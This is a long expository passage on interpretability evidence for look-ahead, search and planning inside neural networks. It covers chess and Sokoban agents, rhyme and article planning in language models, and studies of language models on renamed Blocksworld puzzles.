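Researchers get causal evidence through *intervention*, changing activations while the network runs. They can set activations to zero, add a pattern that a probe has linked to a different plan, or swap in activations recorded on another input (*activation patching*). If changing what the network stores about a later move changes its present move, the network was using something in those activations. Researchers also need to change other activations for comparison, because damaging almost any part of a network has some effect.

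### A chess network that uses its own future moves

Jenner and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero with its tree search switched off. The network was trained on the results of that search, but on its own it takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. It is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on a particular square.

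Jenner and colleagues looked in positions where look-ahead would be most useful. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had a single winning first move and removed those that a weaker version of Leela's network could solve, since these might not need look-ahead. They also removed those that Leela's network itself got wrong, because the researchers wouldn't know which line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

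In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as moving one piece, that altered the preferred move of Leela's network but had little effect on the weaker one. They then ran Leela's network on the original position and patched in the activations of one square in one layer from the changed position. They measured the effect in log odds,

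log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had changed. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

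The second piece of evidence is how the information moves between squares. A transformer does this through *attention heads*, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares, or 4,096 weights in total. In one head, the weight that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination was the largest in 30% of the puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

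Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece. A rook head, for example, connects each square with the squares a rook could reach from it. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that these heads carry from the third move's destination square. Blocking it in the heads for the piece making that move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do once it arrives.

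Finally, a simple probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

The evidence is weaker for the opponent's reply. A player who looks ahead has to expect the pawn to take the knight, but patching the reply's destination didn't have a comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about the opponent's moves with probes, but his patching experiments didn't show that the network relies on it either.

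### One line or several

Cruz's probes could also detect some information about the seventh move of a line, although their accuracy was low at that distance. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth. It responded to certain patterns of captures, whether they came early or late in the line, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. The network may have a general procedure that it applies at several depths, or it may have learned many patterns that each work at several depths. Cruz says he can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

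Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play at a time. To see whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network divided its probability roughly evenly between them. Patching the destination of the *third* move in one line often made the *first* move of the other line more likely. This resembles a player who loses confidence in the last move of one attack and chooses another attack instead.

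The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. The network might therefore score each line separately and compare them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. This should still meet the search criterion if the scores depend on where the lines lead, because a classical planner with a heuristic also scores each state separately and then picks the best score. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line, so I consider the evidence for search in Leela's network suggestive and the evidence for look-ahead strong.

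### When look-ahead runs but doesn't decide the move

A network can also find a move by looking ahead and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move and the last layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues.

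The network showed signs of look-ahead even in puzzles it failed to solve. Patching the third move's destination and removing a single attention weight both had unusually large effects. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

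To test whether this preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the shift also helped with puzzles the network had not already solved internally. In a general set of puzzles, the network solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices more often than ordinary games do, so weakening the preference for safety would improve the network's results on them even where there was no earlier solution to recover.

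People do something similar when they work out that a sacrifice wins, then lose their nerve and play a safe move. We wouldn't conclude that they hadn't looked ahead. Whether a network plays the right move is therefore only weak evidence of whether it looked ahead.

### An agent that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

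Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*) trained a game-playing network using only reward, without giving it the rules or a search procedure. The best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it keeps its activations from one move to the next and can continue processing them. The activations in each layer form a grid that corresponds to the board.

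This agent solved 99% of the test levels. On a harder set, agents of this design solved about 5% more levels when Guez and colleagues made them stand still for several steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Ginsberg thought that a system should be able to do better on a cognitive task by thinking for longer, and the Sokoban agent can. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the agent sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation, and that training encourages this.

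Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, asking whether an agent copes with new levels, learns from little data and benefits from extra time. Bush and colleagues investigated whether an internal plan was behind the behaviour. Their definition of planning requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and let them influence its actions, and they looked for each of these separately.

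To find out whether the agent forms plans, the researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board. Drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

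To test whether these plans influence the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from random probes.

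| Layer changed | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent found the rest. So they seem to have changed its plan, not just its next move.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. In one level, the shortest route for a box led through a corridor, but pushing the box in would have blocked the agent's way to the other side of it. The plan that the probe read from the activations used the corridor at first, but switched to a longer route that worked after the agent had done more computation. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent evaluating a plan and rejecting it. When they made the agent stand still for five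 steps, the plans in its activations became better predictions of its later actions.

### Searching from both ends

The paths in these plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of sequences to search. With three options at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten steps, but two five-step searches, one from each end, can meet in the middle after covering only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 sequences.

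Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how this works in the connections of an agent with the same design. Some of the agent's activation grids each represent one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. The connections between grids extend each path a little at a time from both ends. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

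If a box has two possible paths, they suppress each other until only the stronger is left. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths were active at first, but soon only one was. Removing the connections through which the two directions suppress each other kept both paths active. This is more direct evidence that the network compares paths than the examples from Bush and colleagues.

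The agent compares paths more crudely than a search program does. Its activations don't record path length, but it usually prefers the shorter path because that path tends to connect the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

They also found that the earlier probes had picked up activations that merely correlate with the plan. When they tried to change the agent's next action by altering its planned movements, they succeeded 53% of the time using the grids they had identified, and only 21% of the time using a probe. (For planned box movements, the figures were much closer, at 86% and 83%.)

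Agents of this design seem to meet the search criterion, since they develop several possible paths and choose between them partly by whether each reaches a target or an obstacle. Nobody programmed them to do this, and they don't write anything out. They keep something like a map on which partial paths grow and compete, whereas breadth-first search explores a tree and keeps a list of complete future states. This difference shouldn't exclude them, because how a system stores its alternatives has little to do with whether it works something out or acts from habit.

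The networks also meet the goal criterion, because one half of each path begins at a target. They generalize fairly well. Guez and colleagues trained their agent on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. The agent is not guaranteed to succeed, and it failed on 1% of the ordinary test levels.

### What the wider definition still excludes

If search doesn't need a program, a written record or a tree, almost everything might count as search. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a forum post mostly written in 2022, illustrates the problem. It lists ten steps that a search might involve, such as generating, modifying and eliminating options, and proposes a definition broad enough to cover every combination. Under that definition, even a thermostat could count as searching over the options "up" and "down". The post concludes that the definition is too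 broad to help anyone find search in a network.

Bush and colleagues' conditions are narrower. They exclude a thermostat, which turns the heating on because the room is cold now, without predicting how warm either option would make it. They also exclude the Blocksworld policy, which gives only the next move and so never forms a plan, and a robot that replays a recorded route, which has a plan and acts on it but doesn't evaluate it. Because plans must influence actions, the conditions also exclude a network whose activations contain information about future moves that has no effect on what it does. The forgotten puzzles aren't an example of this, because look-ahead still made the winning move more likely, even though the preference for safety outweighed it.

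A system that follows a single line of play and acts on what it finds is harder to classify. It looks ahead, but it fails the search criterion because it does not compare alternatives. Bush and colleagues' three conditions could be read as allowing it, though they explain in their appendix that they mean an agent that evaluates different possible plans.

The search criterion requires a network to compare where moves lead. If any comparison were enough, the definition would be too easy to meet, because every network that gives a probability to each legal move compares moves in some sense. To test whether a network compares where moves lead, researchers can change what it stores about a later move and see whether its present choice changes.

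It is much harder to show that a large network doesn't search. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead by selecting unusually difficult puzzles and correctly guessing which squares would hold the information. They think Ruoss and colleagues' network, similar in design and strength, may also look ahead or search internally. A study that found nothing in that network might have examined the wrong positions or activations. By contrast, one can check each of Chapman's 152 gates and see that there is no search.

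## A language model that chooses its rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but the last word of a rhyming line must both rhyme with the line before and make sense after the words leading up to it. Researchers have therefore used rhymes to look for planning inside language models, with much the same methods as for chess and Sokoban. Their results mainly test the goal criterion, under which a system plans if a represented goal causes and orders the steps that lead to it.

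### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the same company. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model might have improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The risk is that no rhyme will fit by then, just as no word that rhymes with "grab it" can finish "He ate it quickly on the kitchen". Or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that leads to it.

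Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million *features*, many of which stand for a single recognizable concept. The feature for "green", for instance, is active on the word "green" in many different contexts, even when it is misspelled.

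The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Important contributions came from features that were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The end of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming sounds, which had activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining the sound of "grab it" with the topic of the line only at the last word.

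Because the second network is an imperfect copy, the researchers checked these findings by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make it favour "green" as the last word by suppressing both candidates and adding the feature for "green" at the line break. The same change had no effect at any other token.

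The words in the middle of the line also depended on the choice of rhyme. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". So the model wrote "like" partly because the "rabbit" features were active. Without them, it wrote "a powerful" instead of the comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when the "green" feature was added, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when the "rabbit" feature was added. Some lines led up to the final word less naturally, such as the continuation of a limerick about a bot named Claude, "who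 tried to be helpful and green".

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their second network missed them in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present selected successes. The study shows that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, but not how often. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters.

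### Two definitions

Hanna and Ameisen turned the example into the definition of latent planning outlined earlier. More precisely, once a model has read n tokens, its representation of some word or concept t must meet two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to produce text before t that prepares for it.

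Requiring k to be greater than 1 excludes ordinary prediction of the next token. The second condition excludes cases in which the model represents a later token but doesn't use that representation to choose the tokens before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

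*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Jatin Nainani and colleagues, gives two similar conditions that a partly automated procedure can check. Suppose the model is about to produce the token yₙ and will later produce the token yₘ. A feature has *future-token encoding* if yₘ is among the tokens whose probability it most directly raises. It has *precursor influence* if suppressing it changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ from the output. The model is planning if one feature meets both conditions. If the feature matters only just before yₘ, the model is improvising.

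These definitions can classify the same case differently. Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to suit the goal, while Nainani and colleagues require only that those words change when the goal is suppressed. But precursor influence also requires a token between yₙ and yₘ, and there is none when a model writes "an" because "accountant" comes next. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition therefore excludes the simplest example of planning under Hanna and Ameisen's.

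### Working through "an accountant"

In that example, the prompt is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, continues it with "an".

As with the game-playing networks, a probe that predicts "accountant" at the word "is" wouldn't be enough to show planning, since the model might not use that information to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen demonstrate the problem with another task, in which a model reads the first sentence of a children's story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. For some models, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal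 in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. Presumably it could still choose an animal later by looking back at the story. The words before the animal also suggested little preparation. One story introduced a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many other animals.

The causal evidence is better in the accountant example. At the word "is", features for accounting are active in Qwen-3 14B. They activate features that promote "an", and the model writes "an".

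To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in the middle of unrelated stories, and the models often then produced the corresponding word. To test backward planning, they set the features to zero in examples where a model had correctly chosen "an", which made "an" less likely. In examples where it had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't have this effect.

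The accounting features seem to raise the probability of "an" largely through other features, including those that promote "an", rather than directly through a learned association. Strengthening the accounting features had a much weaker effect when all the other features were held fixed.

The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing "an" is just starting to write that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models do something similar with verbs. If there were 5 dogs and 4 left, the model has to write "there is" rather than "there are" because the number 1 comes next, and it is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single word.

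### Larger models choose the right article

The a/an test has 458 examples: 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". A model that always writes "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report results for "a" and "an" separately. All five Qwen-3 models did well on "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never produced "an", those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes did, and the one with 14 billion did in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

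Given the correct article, even the smaller models often supplied the expected noun, so their failures don't come simply from an inability to produce the noun. On the dogs test, they could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog". In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer features for the planned word were active when the model failed on "an" than when it succeeded.

Changing the features had almost no effect on examples that needed "a". These models write "a" by default, so the later noun affects their choice only when it requires a different word.

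Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual way of training language models does little to encourage planning. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it would have written "a" where the text has "an", it is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained on its own output does have to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training might encourage more planning.

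### Conflicting results on couplets

To test the Qwen-3 models on longer lines, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had the models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line and chose a word with that sound.

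When the researchers replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by their definition. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written after the change, then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. A line that had prepared for the new rhyme should have made it easier to reach, but the model reached it about equally often from either line. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", but rarely anything longer.

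Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both of their conditions. Features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined only at the last word to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

The same small model does sometimes plan when it writes programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer worked. Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The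 others fitted neither label clearly.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?* (not the 2024 paper of the same name), reached a much more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "brick" to a word like "pain", they calculated

change = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

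and added it to the activations at one token, usually the last word of the first line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the change, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

To test whether the words in the middle of the second line had prepared for the rhyme, the researchers gave the model only that line, without its last word, and had it fill in the word again. The model could no longer see the first line, so if it still chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, the rest of the second line must have been leading there. All 23 models did this. The result was similar for lines that the researchers had steered towards a different rhyme while keeping the first line and its topic the same. This suggests that the topic alone, such as darkness leading to "night", doesn't explain the result.

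### Why the findings differ

Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning a "universal mechanism", while Hanna and Ameisen find that even their largest model seldom plans several tokens ahead. Both groups tested Qwen-3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

One reason is that the tests of backward planning measure different things. Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance when the model has no other cue, which can detect slight preparation. Hanna and Ameisen compare two lines while pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which may hide a small contribution from the words in the line. They also identify the rhyme features with a rule that they say misses a fair number of them, whereas an average difference in activations includes whatever distinguishes the two sounds.

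The second method has a corresponding disadvantage, because the difference may include too much. Maar and colleagues also steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and the articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. But the questions about eyes all called for "an" and those about hearts all called for "a", so the difference between them could contain information about the article itself. The steering might have changed the article directly rather than through the noun.

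The studies also define the goal differently. Future-token encoding requires a particular word, so a model that prepares for any word ending in "-ight" could pass the test of Maar and colleagues but fail that of Nainani and colleagues. The finding by Nainani and colleagues about Gemma also concerns a single couplet, while an average over thousands of lines can be above chance even if the model improvises many of them.

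Finally, changing the activations on "brick" might only make the model behave as though the first line had ended in "pain". A model that improvised, looking back for the sound only at the last moment, would also change its rhyme. The information would then be just a record of the previous line, and calling it a goal seems generous. The test with the missing last word partly answers this objection, since it shows that the rhyme affects earlier words too. Haiku is a clearer case, because "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line, so its representation can't be just a record of what the model has read.

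### Does having a goal make it planning?

The strongest argument for the goal criterion is that it picks out a real difference between systems that can't be seen from their success alone. Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both completed the couplet with a rhyme, but the ending helped determine the words before it in Haiku and, as far as anyone could tell, not in Gemma. Haiku wrote "like" partly because "rabbit" was coming. We explain Maya's trip for cash in the same way, by pointing to the coat she will fetch afterwards. The added "rabbit" and "green" endings also suggest that Haiku can build a line towards a goal that the poem gave it no reason to choose, which is hard to explain as recitation.

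Psychologists already use "planning" in this sense to describe how people prepare some of their words before they speak. Maar and colleagues use this comparison with people to answer Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that a system with a fixed time per token can't do principled reasoning. Simple planning based on rules of thumb may be enough for a model or a person to shape a line of verse.

But the goal is only one word, and in the a/an task it affects only one earlier word. A goal can't order the steps that lead to it if there is only one step, so by the definition used here, it is doubtful that "an accountant" meets even the goal criterion. The couplet is a better example.

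No one has shown that Haiku compares the lines its candidate rhymes would lead to. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering multiple possibilities. But it could pick the word whose features are more active without working out what line each would produce. The Sokoban agent provides better evidence of search, because its choice between paths depends partly on whether they reach a target.

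Writing a line also requires very little of a world model. One can describe it as a planning problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token:

γ(s, w) = s followed by w

A language model can output any token in any state, and the token's immediate effect is obvious. In Blocksworld, by contrast, the planner has to keep track of which blocks are clear, and a wrong prediction can make the whole plan impossible. A poet has to foresee whether a sensible rhyme will still be available after "on the kitchen", but choosing the rhyme first largely avoids that problem, so Haiku may not need to.

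There is also little evidence of commitment in Bratman's sense. When Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong article, the best of them still produced the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time. Those models may have persisted with an earlier choice, but they could also have worked out the same answer again, since the question hadn't changed.

It seems reasonable to say that Haiku plans its rhyme, if planning means only that a chosen ending shapes the words before it. It doesn't follow that Haiku can plan in Blocksworld. Hanna and Ameisen found that a model could plan ahead to choose between "a" and "an" but not to rhyme a couplet, and they suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the common ones. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions.

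## Language models on puzzles with the names replaced

We can't tell from Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes how well language models plan when actions have preconditions. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving models Blocksworld problems. Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University replaced the names in these problems to test whether the models met the generalization criterion or were just reproducing plans from their training text.

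### The retrieval argument

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares language models, which are trained on much of the web, to job candidates who practise on lists of interview questions. When interviewers first asked why manhole covers are round, the answer may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has practised such questions.

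He claims that the models reconstruct an answer word by word from patterns in their training text, rather than looking up a stored one as a database would. He calls this *approximate retrieval*. The result can be a text that nobody has written before. It can also be a valid plan, but nothing in the process ensures that it is.

His argument about GPT-4 goes roughly like this:

1. A model that returns a valid plan has either planned or retrieved something similar from its training text.
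2. Replacing the names in a problem makes no difference to a planner, because the actions still have the same preconditions and effects.
3. It makes retrieval much harder, because little of the training text resembles the renamed problem.
4. So if a model's score collapses when the names change, its earlier successes probably came from retrieval.

The test is older than language models. In 1998, Drew McDermott included renamed problems in the International Planning Competition to check that the planners worked in any *domain* (a set of actions and rules, such as Blocksworld's).

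### Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of planning problems that a program generates and translates into English. VAL checks the plans that models return. The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A second domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck and plane. Both domains also have versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names. The Blocksworld version with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld.

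Here is one of its problems before and after renaming. A red block and a yellow block are also on the table, and they become objects a and d.

| | Plain version | Renamed version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The blue block is on the orange block | Object b craves object c |
| Goal | The orange block is on the blue block | Object c craves object b |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
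| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The rules change in the same way. In the plain version, you can pick up a block only if it is clear and on the table and your hand is empty. In the renamed version, you can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and there is "harmony". In a version with random strings, this action is called "u64y1a9apusmslxb".

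Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the 600 problems in English without a worked example. It solved 210 with the plain names, one with the misleading words and none with random strings. They concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect reasoning.

They also used GPT-4's plans as a starting point for LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans. With the plain names, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. With the misleading names, GPT-4's plan didn't help, and LPG needed 16.1 steps. So GPT-4's wrong plans were often close to a right one, but only when the names were familiar. Feedback also helped more with the plain names. When VAL reported the errors and GPT-4 could try again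 up to 15 times, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 plain problems it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 renamed ones.

OpenAI's o1 was the first model to make real progress on the renamed problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, the version released in September 2024. They also generated a new set of random names, because Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time and might have been in the model's training data. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added the corresponding result for the smaller o1-mini.

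| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

In the Logistics domain, o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% when random names replaced the original ones. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in every version, in well under a second. Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier language models as approximate retrievers. Later models do far better on renamed problems, as the next section describes, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

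### Four ways for a problem to be new

Changing the names is only one way to make a problem new. A problem can also be new because it arranges the same number of blocks differently, uses more blocks, or comes from a new domain with different actions and rules. A model can succeed with one of these changes and fail with another.

A new instance is the easiest of these to handle, and small instances are hardly new. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, so each starting state has 12 other states as possible goals. The names can be assigned in six ways, and if problems that differ only in names are counted once, there are only 13 × 12 / 6 = 26 three-block problems with a fully specified goal. A model may well have seen all of them in some form. Even so, GPT-3 solved only 122 of PlanBench's 600 problems after training on 1,000 others with their solutions. Kambhampati thinks more training of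 this kind might raise the score but would only turn planning into retrieval.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested one small model, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, on new instances, new names and new domains. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 40,000 solved problems from ten competition domains. On new problems from the same domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, ranging from 16% in Satellite to 100% in two other domains.

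To test the model on new names, the researchers trained another copy on problems whose names changed from one problem to the next, so that it couldn't learn what a name meant. This copy produced valid plans for 71.4% of new problems with arbitrary names. It scored 100% in Blocksworld, compared with the original's 90%, but zero in a domain called Maintenance, where the original scored 98%.

The new domains were Rover and Briefcase, with 250 problems each. Neither copy produced a single valid plan. Most of the plans followed the required format and relatively few contained impossible actions, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned to use the rules of an unfamiliar domain to tell which actions were possible, but not to choose the ones that led to the goal.

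The experiment used one small model and ten training domains, and Belcamino and colleagues warn against drawing a general conclusion from it. But it shows that a model can pass one test of generalization and fail another, because the second copy solved every renamed Blocksworld problem in the test and none of the Briefcase problems.

### Taller towers

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested larger problems. In the simplest ones, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. They showed the models worked examples with 2 or 3 blocks and then asked for towers of 3 to 20 blocks.

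GPT-4 solved 3.8% of these problems without any examples. It solved 59.3% when the examples explained how to build this kind of tower, and 51.3% when they explained a method for any Blocksworld problem, taking everything apart and rebuilding it. But with either explanation, its accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew. Stechly and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had not learned the procedure, because the same procedure works for a tower of any height.

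We can learn little about search from the failure, because these problems don't require any. The goal already gives the order of the blocks, so a solver only has to keep adding the next one, a simple rule that GPT-4 failed to follow for long enough.

o1-preview also struggled with size. It solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, even with the plain names. However, these problems were written in PDDL, the formal language that classical planners use, while the smaller ones were in English. GPT-4 had solved only half as many of the original problems in PDDL as in English, so the change of format may explain part of o1-preview's drop. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had limited how long this early version could reason.

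### The Illusion of Thinking

In the best-known study of larger instances, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, though they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

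*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that such a test has to distinguish the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. (One of its human authors credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) A long solution to the Tower of Hanoi isn't necessarily difficult. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. A model could know this and still be unable to write out every move. At ten tokens per move, for example, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks won't fit into 64,000 tokens.

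The token limit can't easily explain why the models failed while they had tokens left. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later experiment with the Tower of Hanoi in which no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, and concludes that the limit wasn't the main problem. But a model that has learned to avoid very long answers might also stop before reaching the limit.

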